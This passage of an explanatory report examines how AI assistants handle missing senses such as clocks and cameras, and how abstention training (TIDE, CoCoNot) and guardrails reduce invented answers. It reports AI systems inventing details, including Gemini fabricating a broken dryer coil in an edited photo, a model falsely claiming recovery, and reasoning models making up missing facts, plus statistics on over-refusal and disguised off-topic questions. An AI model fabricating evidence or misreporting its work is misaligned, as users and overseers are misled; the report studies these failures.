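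Measuring a duration is simpler, as long as software does it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* suggests that a model could in theory estimate how long it has been writing from the amount of text it has produced, if it knew its own speed, which it normally doesn't. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) points out that the same 200 tokens (word fragments) of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. When he asked models how long they had taken over a task, GPT-4o answered 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 answered 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. After a ten-minute job with several steps, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds".

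Garikaparthi concludes that timestamps aren't enough and that models need training with timing signals. That may be true when an assistant has to predict how long a job will take. But to report how long a finished run took, a program only has to record the start and end times and subtract, which would have given five seconds for Husk's mile.

### How a voice model could hear time pass

OpenAI's earlier voice modes worked in turns. A small program called a turn detector used silence to estimate when the user had finished speaking, and the language model began processing the recording only after that.

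GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, has no turn detector between the user and the model. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that audio streams into the model throughout the conversation and that the model can listen and speak at the same time, which engineers call *full-duplex*. The model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a stronger text model that works in the background.

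The old design lost the pause between two recordings, but now the silence itself is input. OpenAI hasn't published how finely GPT-Live divides the audio. A similar model, which the AI company Thinking Machines previewed in May 2026, alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound and producing 200 milliseconds of its own, according to the company's *Interaction Models*. At that rate, a five-second silence would arrive as 25 pieces and the 10 minutes and 12 seconds that ChatGPT reported to Husk would arrive as 3,060, so the two runs would no longer give the model the same input. Thinking Machines lists "How long did it take me to run one mile?" among the questions that models working in turns can't answer accurately.

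Even with a trace of the elapsed time, the model has to learn to turn thousands of nearly identical pieces of silence into a number of minutes, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will do so accurately. The model can also lose the trace when a long conversation outgrows GPT-Live's context, because the system compacts what came before and hands the conversation to a fresh copy of the model. If compaction shortens a ten-minute silence to a few words, the new copy can't recover how long the silence lasted.

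### Whether GPT-Live can run a timer

OpenAI attributes "a better sense of time" to the continuous design but gives no measurement of it. The tests it published at launch covered the flow of conversation, science questions, web search and telephone support. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a newsletter article from that month, noted that every comparison was with OpenAI's previous voice mode. When OpenAI opened the model to other companies in September, it added results on turn-taking and tool use, but none on timekeeping.

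Outside researchers haven't tested GPT-Live's timekeeping. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on eight conversational actions, such as waiting, interrupting and recovering from an interruption, but it didn't include timekeeping or GPT-Live. *Game-Time* (2025) is more relevant because it tested whether voice models could keep to a tempo or speak in time with the user. Nearly all of them did much worse under such constraints, but the test predates GPT-Live.

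The most encouraging evidence comes from TimeSpeak, a test built by Thinking Machines. It checks whether a model speaks at the times the user asked for, such as reminding the user to breathe in and out every four seconds. A reply counts only if both the words and the timing are right. According to *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, a third-party summary of the company's announcement, Thinking Machines' model scored 64.7 and an OpenAI voice model scored 4.3. The company was testing its own product, and keeping a four-second rhythm is easier than timing a ten-minute run. But a difference that large suggests that continuous listening can help a model keep track of time.

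Nobody appears to have published a test of whether GPT-Live could have timed Husk. Running one would be easy. A tester could ask it to time intervals of ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, some silent and some full of talk, and compare its answers with a stopwatch. In some trials, the tester should announce the end of a mile after five seconds, as Husk did. Other trials should come late in a long conversation, after compaction.

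Developers don't need to wait for the result, because they can connect a real timer. GPT-Live can call tools, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes how operators attach their own. The main risk is delay. Tool calls run on a separate path from the audio so that a slow one doesn't interrupt the conversation. If the request to start the timer takes three seconds and the request to stop it takes one, the timer will show two seconds less than the run took. The operator can avoid this by recording when the words "go" and "I'm back" arrived. OpenAI's server already uses timing signals to determine who is speaking. An assistant that has only its sense of elapsed time should present the result as an estimate.

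### What a camera adds, and what it gets wrong

GPT-Live accepts photos but not live video, so anyone who wants to share live video while talking has to switch to ChatGPT's older Advanced voice mode. For the question about the stove, one photo is often enough for the assistant to answer, provided it reads the photo correctly.

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models use a camera they control. In one task, a model had to identify a partly hidden object in a simulated scene, and could move the camera around, up and down, or closer before answering. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 80%, depending on the model and on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the same harness, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 80%, GPT-6 Astra 75%, Claude Opus 5 55% and GPT-5.6 Sol 50%.

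The scores move in steps of five points, which suggests that each system was tested on 20 objects, too few for the ranking to mean much. A score of 16 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%, and even the top of that range is below the 98% an assistant would need, by the stove calculation, before reassuring anyone. These figures show what to expect when a pot covers half the controls, but they don't predict accuracy on a clear photo of a stove, because a knob in plain view is easier to read than a half-hidden object.

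A worse failure is to invent a detail and then produce a picture of it. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* describes a Reddit user who sent Gemini a photo of the inside of a broken dryer. Gemini said the heating element had a break. The user couldn't see one and asked for an arrow showing where it was. Gemini returned an edited photo with an arrow pointing to a broken coil that wasn't in the original.

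The story rests on a single Reddit post, but the mechanism is well understood. An image model asked to add an arrow to a photo generates the whole picture again, and if it has been told of a fault, it can draw one. Here the assistant started with real evidence and replaced it with a generated picture, whereas an assistant that describes a photo it never received has no evidence to start with. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software draw the arrow on top of the user's own photo. The arrow might still point at an intact coil, but the user could see that the coil was intact.

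Evidence from a camera also goes out of date. In one of the LEGO-building cases that Dai and colleagues describe, the supporting bricks had slipped by about 7 centimetres. Claude Opus 5 said it had recovered from the problem but kept planning to build at the old position. In simulated homes, models often scheduled an action correctly but didn't get the device into the required state by the deadline. Of 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 met every requirement on ten, and two OpenAI models did so on eight. So an assistant that schedules a stove to switch off at nine has no basis for saying at ten that it is off unless it has checked.

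### Looking again

When the first view doesn't settle a question, an assistant with a movable camera can look from somewhere else. *PhysVLM-AVR* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. The system judges whether everything it has seen so far is enough to answer the question. If so, it answers. Otherwise it takes the action likely to reveal the most about the answer and judges again, up to a fixed number of steps.

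In a simplified form, the expected gain from an action a is

gain(a) = H(Y | h) − E[H(Y | h, o<sub>a</sub>)],

where Y is the true answer, h is what the system has seen, o<sub>a</sub> is what it would see after the action, and H is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that three of a stove's four knobs are visibly off, a pot hides the fourth, and the chance that the fourth is on is 10%. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits. Zooming in on the three visible knobs gains nothing. A view from the left that is sure to show the fourth gains the full 0.47 bits, and a view from above that has an even chance of being lost in steam gains about 0.23. The system should look from the left.

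The researchers tested models in simulated scenes of stacked and hidden objects:

| Model | Judged correctly whether the first view was enough | Steps that revealed something relevant | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 51% | 46% |
| PhysVLM-AVR-3B, the researchers' own | 91% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 31% | 30% |
| Embodied-Reasoner-7B | 20% | 11% | 2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can learn to notice missing information but struggle to find it and put it together. The figures in the first column may overstate the models' ability. Most of the questions were designed to need more than one look, so a model that always asked for another view would also score well. The low figures in the last column are harder to dismiss.

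These are older models, but the newer ones in the *Words to World* tests had a related weakness. The number of views they took was not significantly related to how much of the object was hidden. They stopped too early on hard cases and kept looking at easy ones, which suggests they were poor at judging when they had seen enough.

Sometimes no available view is enough. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, a model could choose only between possible answers and further actions, so it could not give up. A real product needs to allow that. After its last permitted look, the assistant could say, "I checked from three sides, but a pot hides the fourth knob." In a chat without a movable camera, the assistant can look again by asking for a particular photo, such as one taken from the left with the pot out of the way.

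### Blind users

Blind people often can't tell when a knob they are asking about is out of frame, and they are less able than sighted people to check the answer. In 2018 Danna Gurari and colleagues published VizWiz, a collection of over 31,000 spoken questions that blind people recorded about photos they had taken with their phones. Many photos were blurred or missed their subject, and the people hired to answer judged more than a quarter of the questions unanswerable.

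Today's assistants reply fluently to such photos, so users have more trouble noticing when a photo is bad. In a 2024 study by Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 16 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an AI app that described scenes. On average, they rated their trust in its descriptions at 2.4 out of 4. Some used it to avoid touching dangerous objects, so an invented description could lead to injury.

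Live video helps with framing but doesn't remove the problem. Ruei-Che Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 on eight blind or visually impaired people who tried ChatGPT's voice mode with video in unfamiliar places. It was useful for still scenes but inadequate when things moved, and it misjudged distances. It also invented details and replied as if participants could see. Both studies are small and used older systems, so they are better evidence of the kinds of errors than of how often current products make them.

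Blocking questions about the user's surroundings would be especially harmful here, since people use the product to ask them. A blind user living alone gets less from being told to go and check, but under the decision rule this does little to justify answering on weaker evidence. If declining is worth nothing to the user, instead of 0.2, the threshold for saying that the stove is off falls only from 98.4% to 98.0%, because a wrong answer is so dangerous. Better evidence would help far more. Instead of replying that the image is unclear, the assistant can guide the camera: "I can see three knobs. Move the phone slowly to the left."

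### The privacy cost of an extra sense

A sensor collects information the whole time it is on, even if the user needs it for only one question. To time a mile, a microphone would have to stay on for the whole run. ChatGPT's voice feature can stay on that long because it keeps running while the phone is locked. OpenAI stores the audio from GPT-Live conversations, and the video from its older Advanced mode, for 30 days. By default it doesn't train models on these clips, but it may train on the transcripts, depending on the user's plan and settings. Deleting a chat also deletes its clips within 30 days, unless OpenAI keeps them for security, safety or legal reasons.

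Only the account holder has those controls, and other people in the room may not know that the phone is listening. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may respond when people are talking to one another, so it plainly processes what they say. The issue will grow if assistants become permanent fixtures in the home. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans a portable speaker without a screen that relies on GPT-Live and learns about its owner over time. Other people's privacy will depend largely on whether such a device sends sound to OpenAI only after someone addresses it.

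Developers can avoid much of this cost by choosing the least revealing source that answers the question:

| Question | Less revealing | More revealing |
|---|---|---|
| "Time my mile" | Two clock readings | A microphone left on for the whole run |
| "Is my stove on?" | The stove's own on/off status | A camera in the kitchen |
| "Where is the nearest pharmacy?" | The user's location, read once | Continuous location tracking |
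| "What does this label say?" | One photo | Live video of the room |

In the first two rows, the less revealing source is also the more accurate one. This isn't always true. For example, a blind person crossing an unfamiliar station may reasonably accept live video because a single photo wouldn't help.

More data doesn't reliably improve answers either. In another of the *Words to World* tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed patients from recorded body signals and could choose how many more hours of data to request. It used 6.4 hours on average and ranked a correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases. When the researchers made it take nine hours, it did so in 53%. With about 30 cases, that difference is a single patient, so the extra hours exposed more of each patient's record for no measurable benefit.

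## Training a model to decline when evidence is missing

Developers can't give a model every sense it lacks, so the model also has to recognise when it has no evidence for an answer. Further training can teach this, but it usually makes the model decline some questions it could have answered.

### Refusal tuning and CoCoNot

An early method, refusal tuning, used a model's own mistakes to build training examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first asked a model every question in a training set. They then added a second question to each example, asking whether the model was sure of its answer. The example ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. Even the unsure examples contained the correct answer, so the model was trained to state facts as well as express doubt.

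After this training, LLaMA-7B, a small open model, declined 97% of a set of questions with false premises, compared with 18% after ordinary training on the same material. A model that declined everything would have scored 100%, so this result doesn't show that LLaMA-7B could tell good questions from bad ones. On ordinary questions, however, models trained this way were generally better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

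Refusal tuning would teach a model to be sure of "off" without evidence on questions like the one about the stove, because the "sure" label depends on whether the model's guess was right, and "off" usually is. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes refusal tuning as widely used and extends it to models that read documents along with the question.

CoCoNot, the 2024 dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, also includes training examples. Brahman and colleagues generated these artificially, pairing each request with a suitable reply. When they fine-tuned already trained assistants directly on the examples, the assistants declined too often and lost some general ability. Training low-rank adapters instead, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged, gave a better balance.

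To detect excessive declining, CoCoNot includes a contrast set of 379 requests that resemble the others but deserve an answer. A suitable contrast to "When did George Orwell write 'Tom Sawyer'?" would be the same question about *Animal Farm*. There are also about 1,000 contrast examples for training. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, measured their effect on Llama-3 8B, another small open model:

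| Added to ordinary training conversations | Unsupported requests declined | Contrast requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 1% |
| About 10,000 refusals | 86% | 32% |
| The refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples | 88% | 18% |
| The same, plus a refusal token | 90% | 13% |

A refusal token is a marker the model writes before its reply to show that a refusal follows. The developer can make the model decline more or less often by changing how probable the marker must be before the model uses it.

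Training a model to decline some questions can also make it decline unrelated ones. When Jain and colleagues added only refusals of questions about dates and recent events to the training data, the model began to decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

The percentages depend on which model judges the responses. In a September 2025 re-run of the test that Brahman and colleagues designed, GPT-4o declined 17% of the contrast requests according to one judge and 4% according to another. The same judge scored every row of the table, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single percentage.

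### How TIDE works

CoCoNot's contrast requests are worded differently from its other requests. But when a photo is missing, the user's words are the same as when it is present, so the model has to learn to decide from the image alone whether to answer. Ahmed and colleagues designed a two-stage method for this, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence).

Stage 1 teaches the model to match questions with images. It trains only the projector, the part of a vision-language model that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Each question comes with five candidate images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of another kind, and two that belong to other questions. The software measures the similarity s between the question and each image, then turns the similarities into a probability for the right image:

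P = exp(s<sub>0</sub>/0.2) / [exp(s<sub>0</sub>/0.2) + exp(s<sub>1</sub>/0.2) + … + exp(s<sub>4</sub>/0.2)].

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the similarity for the right image, and the penalty is −log P. If all five similarities are equal, P is 1/5 and the penalty is 2.32 bits. If the right image has a similarity of 0.6 and the other four each have 0.2, then P is 20.1/(20.1 + 4 × 2.7), or 65%, and the penalty falls to 0.62 bits.

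Nothing in Stage 1 tells the model to decline. On its own, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 73%.

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a related contrast rules out any model that ignores images. It scores each image by how much more probable it makes the correct answer than a blank would, p(a|q,v)/p(a|q,∅). When the training compares images, however, the blank term is the same for all of them and cancels:

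[p(a|q,v<sub>0</sub>)/p(a|q,∅)] / Σ<sub>k</sub> [p(a|q,v<sub>k</sub>)/p(a|q,∅)] = p(a|q,v<sub>0</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> p(a|q,v<sub>k</sub>).

The model's response to a blank therefore never affects the penalty. Training a model with this version left mirages near their original level. The proof doesn't cover the similarity version that TIDE uses, so the evidence for TIDE comes from its test results.

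Stage 2 supplies the missing examples. It shows the model each question four times, with the user's words unchanged. For "Is the burner on?", the versions might be:

| Version | Image | Reply the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The stove | "Yes" |
| Blank | A black rectangle | It can't answer because the image is blank |
| Wrong, same kind | A photo of a kitchen sink | It can't answer because the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
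| Wrong, other kind | A scanned invoice | The same |

All four versions of each question count equally towards the training loss. The researchers trained low-rank adapters on the language model, using 12,000 examples made from 3,000 questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this training took about half an hour on one GPU, while Stage 1 took about two hours.

### What TIDE gained and what it cost

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For three of the models, they repeated the training with different random seeds, which set random choices such as the order of the examples. This made 15 runs in total. The test used 1,000 new questions, each in the same four versions.

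The mirage rate fell in every run, from 45–88% in the original models to 3–18% in the trained ones. The researchers had seen 712 of the test questions, or related material, during earlier development, which could have made the recipe look better than it was. On the other 288 questions, the rates fell from 40–86% to 2–12%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that earlier exposure.

The gain varied greatly with the type of image. These are the mirage rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds:

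| Image shown | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 74% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other kind | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong, same kind | 38% | 24% |

Mirages on black images almost disappeared in all 15 runs. Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one were always the hardest to catch, and some may be impossible to catch. If a doctor asks whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture but the model receives another patient's chest X-ray, that image will also show either a fracture or none. The model is trained to decline in this case, but nothing in the image indicates that it is the wrong one.

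If a model is trained on equal numbers of X-rays from the right and the wrong patient, and can't tell them apart, the best it can do is assign declining a probability of one half. This may partly explain why small differences between training runs tip a model towards answering or declining, though the researchers didn't test this. A hospital needs to check the patient's identity in its records, because the model can't do so from the image.

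The cost of TIDE is false declines, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For 1,000 questions with valid images and 1,000 with blank or wrong ones, the rates give these counts:

| Model | Mirages on 1,000 invalid questions | False declines on 1,000 valid questions | Correct answers on 1,000 valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 | 26 | 470 |
| Seed 0 | 144 | 35 | 526 |
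| Seed 1 | 55 | 238 | 464 |
| Seed 2 | 58 | 250 | 457 |
| Seed 3 | 121 | 71 | 517 |

Seed 0 prevents 306 mirages and adds nine false declines, which is an excellent tradeoff. Seed 2 prevents 86 more mirages than seed 0 but adds another 215 false declines.

The trade-off looks far worse in a product where evidence is rarely missing. Suppose that 500 out of 100,000 questions lack a valid image. Compared with seed 0, seed 2 would prevent 43 more mirages but cause about 21,400 more false declines, or roughly 500 for each mirage prevented. An operator should choose seed 2 only if a mirage is hundreds of times worse than a false decline.

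A developer who chose a model by mirage rate alone would have picked a run of InternVL3-8B that had the lowest rate, 3%. That run falsely declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

A developer can shift the balance between false declines and mirages after training. Both of TIDE's decline sentences begin with the same word, so the developer can lower that word's score at the start of a reply, much as Jain and colleagues adjusted their refusal token. On a separate set of development questions, this reduced seed 2's false declines from 29% to 10% but raised its mirages from 6% to 10%. At the same rate of false declines, seeds 0 and 2 had nearly equal mirage rates, so most of the difference between them seems to be how readily they decline.

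Instructions alone did somewhat worse. When told to decline if the image didn't support an answer, the original model had a mirage rate of 7% and a false decline rate of 38% on the development questions. Making it first judge whether the image supported the question cut mirages to under 1% but raised false declines to 71%.

It isn't clear that Stage 1 is worth including. With seed 2, Stage 2 alone had the same 6% mirage rate on those questions and fewer false declines (22% instead of 29%). On MMStar, a separate set of image questions, the full recipe lowered mirages from 38% to 5% without reducing accuracy, and Stage 2 alone lowered them to 7%. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with Stage 2.

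### New subjects and blurred photos

To test TIDE on unfamiliar material, Ahmed and colleagues repeated Stage 2 ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten subject areas. The average mirage rate on the omitted area was 9%, about the same as with the full recipe. False declines were less predictable, reaching 59% on pathology images and 33% on a set of expert medical questions when those areas were left out of training. A developer therefore needs to test the model on valid questions from any new subject, even if it already declines invalid ones well.

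Poor photos also make a trained model decline more. With moderate blur, the Stage 2 model declined 44% of valid questions and the original model declined 13%, but both answered 36% correctly, so the extra declines seem mostly to have replaced wrong answers. With heavy blur, the Stage 2 model declined 75% and answered 15% correctly, while the original answered 23% correctly. For blind users, TIDE's fixed sentence would be less useful than guidance on retaking the photo.

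### Why generic refusals were not enough

TIDE might work simply because it trains the model to reply "I can't answer". To test this, Ahmed and colleagues kept the same number of examples and the same decline sentence but removed the blank and wrong images. Instead, they used 36 question templates to train the model to decline questions that no photo could answer, such as who took it, what lay outside the frame or what happened next.

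This training left the mirage rate at 77%, whereas all four versions together brought it down to 6%. The model falsely declined only 0.4% of valid questions, so it hadn't learned to decline in general. It answered about 40% of the questions with invalid images in three areas that involve reading text in images, where questions resembled the templates, and at least 95% in the other seven areas. It had apparently learned which questions to decline from their wording, without checking the image. Half the time, it gave exactly the same reply to the right image and to a wrong one of the same kind.

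Two more seeds gave similar results. A larger and more varied set of questions might work better, but the experiment is strong evidence that practice at declining doesn't by itself teach a model to check for evidence.

The habit of declining spread to trivia in the experiment by Jain and colleagues but hardly spread here, probably because Ahmed and colleagues also included 3,000 valid questions with answers, which worked like a contrast set.

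The wrong images didn't need careful selection, since training with randomly picked ones gave a 6% mirage rate. Using the same decline sentence for every invalid image also gave a 6% rate. To apply the method to time, a developer could pair "Time my mile" with a working clock in some examples and no clock in others. This would probably teach the model more than a collection of impossible questions about time.

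### Reasoning models that notice the problem and answer anyway

Like the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, reasoning models may notice that they can't answer a question and answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact or had some other flaw. One problem used an operation ⊗ without defining it. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to reply "I don't know".

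The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. At other times they kept returning to the same difficulty until they ran out of space, even after writing that the problem might be missing information.

The researchers interrupted the models during their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. They also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. Most of the classifiers were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning.

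Their remedy uses such a classifier as a monitor and doesn't retrain the model. If the monitor finds that the problem is probably unsolvable, the software inserts a warning that information may be missing and that the model must not make assumptions. It also lets the model stop early. The table shows the results on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems:

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before → after | Solvable problems answered correctly, before → after |
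|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy. But the accuracy figures don't include every false decline, because declining a solvable problem that the model would have got wrong leaves accuracy unchanged. The warning mattered more than the early stop. Without the warning, early stopping raised the share of invented answers in R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 28% to 33%.

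AbstentionBench found that reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer. Work by Liu and colleagues suggests that a model can still notice a flawed problem after such training, and that the weakness may be in acting on what it notices.

The same gap appears with video. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of physics scenes in which one change, such as hiding part of the action, makes the outcome impossible to determine. It scored 16 vision-language models on both answering the clear version and declining the unclear one, and the best score was only 0.292. Yet simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could correctly rank an answerable scene against an unanswerable one up to 91% of the time. Models also detected an impossibility in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

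Training can also strengthen the internal signal. When Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar ranking test for valid and invalid images, their classifiers scored 83% on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 93% after Stage 2. *Dr. No* (2026) instead adjusts internal features while the model runs. This made small open models better at declining, especially when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question, but it helped less with questions that required combining several documents.

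### How far the results apply to frontier assistants

Most of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The best indication of what happens at larger sizes comes from three models in the same Qwen family:

| Parameters | Mirages before TIDE | Mirages after TIDE | False declines after TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| 32 billion | 39% | 11% | 7% |
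| 72 billion | 28% | 10% | 5% |

Larger models produced fewer mirages before training, so they had less to gain from it, and it seemed to cause fewer false declines in them. But Ahmed and colleagues trained the two larger models only once each, and the smallest model's results varied enough across its four seeds that the fall in false declines could be partly luck. After training, the largest model still produced mirages in 26% of cases when given a wrong image of the same kind.

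The details of the recipe may not work as well on other models. When the researchers reversed the two stages, the mirage rate was 55% in the smallest model, worse than with no training, but only 2% in the largest. So a frontier developer would have to repeat such experiments on its own model.

Frontier models also have these weaknesses. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three frontier models on 2,079 questions and found that they rarely declined under ordinary prompts. The models did decline when evidence was absent, but they tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. This resembles TIDE's difficulty with plausible wrong images. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that better prompts won't be enough and that models need training in when to decline.

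OpenAI's results on missing charts also suggest that training can help frontier models, though nobody outside the company can tell whether its training examples resembled TIDE's.

A developer who adopts TIDE should add a fifth version of each question, with no image. Ahmed and colleagues used black rectangles for the blank images, but a failed upload usually leaves the model with no image. A model that has learned to recognise a black rectangle may not notice when the image is missing, and the main tests didn't cover this.

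Operators have fewer options than model developers. TIDE changes a model's weights, so an operator could apply it to an open model such as Qwen but not to a closed one available only through an API. With a closed model, the operator depends on the developer's training, but can use the paired test to check how well that training works in its own product.

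## Checks and limits placed around the model

An operator who builds on a closed model can't retrain it, but can add software that inspects the question, the context or the answer. With an open model, the software can also read the model's internal activity. The simplest checks tend to be the most reliable, because they test facts about the product that a program can look up.

### Checking whether an attachment arrived

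When a user asks "What does this photo show?", a few lines of code can check whether the request going to the model contains an image. The code should inspect the request itself rather than rely on a count of the files the user selected, because in tests by Asadi and colleagues, a wrong count was enough to undo the chat apps' safeguards.

An image can also arrive blank. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that measures how much the brightness varies across an image and flags images that are nearly uniform. If there is no image, the software substitutes a black one, which the gate then flags. The gate caught all 4,751 black images in their collection and wrongly flagged 120 of 14,253 real ones, or 0.8%. It wrongly flagged low-contrast images most often, including 3.5% of the real microscope images. The check took about 15 milliseconds. Miah and colleagues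 call the category "blank or noise", but every image in it was black, so the test doesn't show whether the gate catches random noise.

A check for a missing photo won't catch problems with what a photo shows, such as a sink instead of a stove. It also doesn't establish whether the question needs a photo. A user whose upload failed may have described a bird well enough for the assistant to identify it. So adding a line to the context, such as "No image reached the model", is usually better than blocking the question. The model can then ask for the photo or work from the description.

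Anthropic also has the model check for missing files. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) warns that a prompt can imply a file is present when the person forgot to upload it, "so Claude checks for itself". Unlike a program, a model may fail to follow the instruction, but the instruction also covers references that are hard for a program to recognise, such as "the contract I sent you yesterday".

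### Listing the senses and tools in the system prompt

An operator can also list in the system prompt which features the product has and lacks, such as a clock or a camera. The product should generate this list from whatever is connected in that session. Otherwise the assistant will keep denying that it has a clock after the operator adds one.

Claude's apps already supply the first half of such a list. Willison quotes Claude as saying that, in its context, the published prompt is followed by blocks about whichever features are enabled, such as memory, web search and file creation. When Willison asked, Claude also listed its tools, including one that searches for places and one that fetches sports data.

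Statements about what a model lacks seem to be rarer, but the Fable 5.1 prompt contains one. It tells Claude that it has no access to product documentation and that, if someone asks how many messages they can send, it should say it doesn't know. A sentence saying that the model has no clock would work the same way.

The list takes up a few dozen words of context, but the model still has to apply it, and models differ greatly in how well they apply instructions about evidence. Miah and colleagues gave 14 vision-language models questions with a matching image, an unrelated image or a black one. One prompt told the models to answer directly. A second told them to classify the image first and to decline if it was blank or irrelevant. With the second prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15% of the invalid images, down from 76% with the first. Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model, still accepted 79%.

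### Filtering questions by topic

A topic filter is a classifier that compares the user's question with the purpose in the system prompt and stops the question if they don't match. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one without real user data. They used GPT-4o to generate system prompts for specialised assistants, with on-topic and off-topic questions for each, and trained small classifiers on the result. Of the questions the best classifier stopped, 99% were off-topic (its precision), and it stopped 99% of all off-topic questions (its recall). Each check took about 0.03 seconds.

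Those scores come from questions that GPT-4o also wrote. On JailbreakBench, other researchers' collection of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier's recall was only 68%. Chua and colleagues also note that the method suits assistants with a well-defined job, since "off-topic" means very little for an assistant that will chat about anything.

An operator could skip the special classifier and ask a general model to do the sorting, with "none of these" as an option, but the model may not use that option reliably. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test in which four models sorted 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 available categories. The models rejected between 3% and 64% of them, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. The test didn't measure how many valid documents they would have rejected, so even the setup that reached 64% might wrongly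 reject many valid documents.

A newer kind of filter reads the model's internal activity before the model writes anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, find the layer of an open model where in-scope and out-of-scope questions are easiest to separate, and train a simple classifier there. To set its threshold, they score M questions known to be in scope and choose a cut-off that a share ε of them exceed. The chance of wrongly stopping a new in-scope question is then at most

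ε + 1/(M + 1).

With 199 calibration questions and ε = 5%, the limit is 5.5%. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions, and the filter could meet it without catching anything.

The filter's accuracy depends on how similar the out-of-scope questions are to the permitted ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-scope questions, the filter blocked no permitted questions when the two groups covered clearly different subjects, such as travel and banking. When both groups were about banking and only some kinds of question were permitted, it wrongly blocked 18% of the permitted ones. Four older methods did much worse, blocking between 83% and nearly 100% of the permitted banking questions.

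An average can also hide differences between groups. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which describes a similar filter, warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly across topics and groups of users. An operator should therefore measure wrongful rejections separately for groups such as people who write in a second language.

### OffTopicEval

Lei, Gumma and colleagues published the broadest test of whether models themselves stay on topic, *OffTopicEval*, in September 2025. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt set out what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with examples and a standard reply to out-of-scope requests.

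Every assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 it should refuse. The second group came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers also had a model rewrite each of these to look like part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same answer. These are selected results in English:

| Model | Accepted valid questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
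|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 78% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

These models are all at least a year old, so the differences between their results matter more than the results themselves. The strongest closed models did well, while most of the open ones failed once someone disguised the question. Strangely, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the disguised questions than the plain ones. It may have been reacting more to suspicious wording than to the subject.

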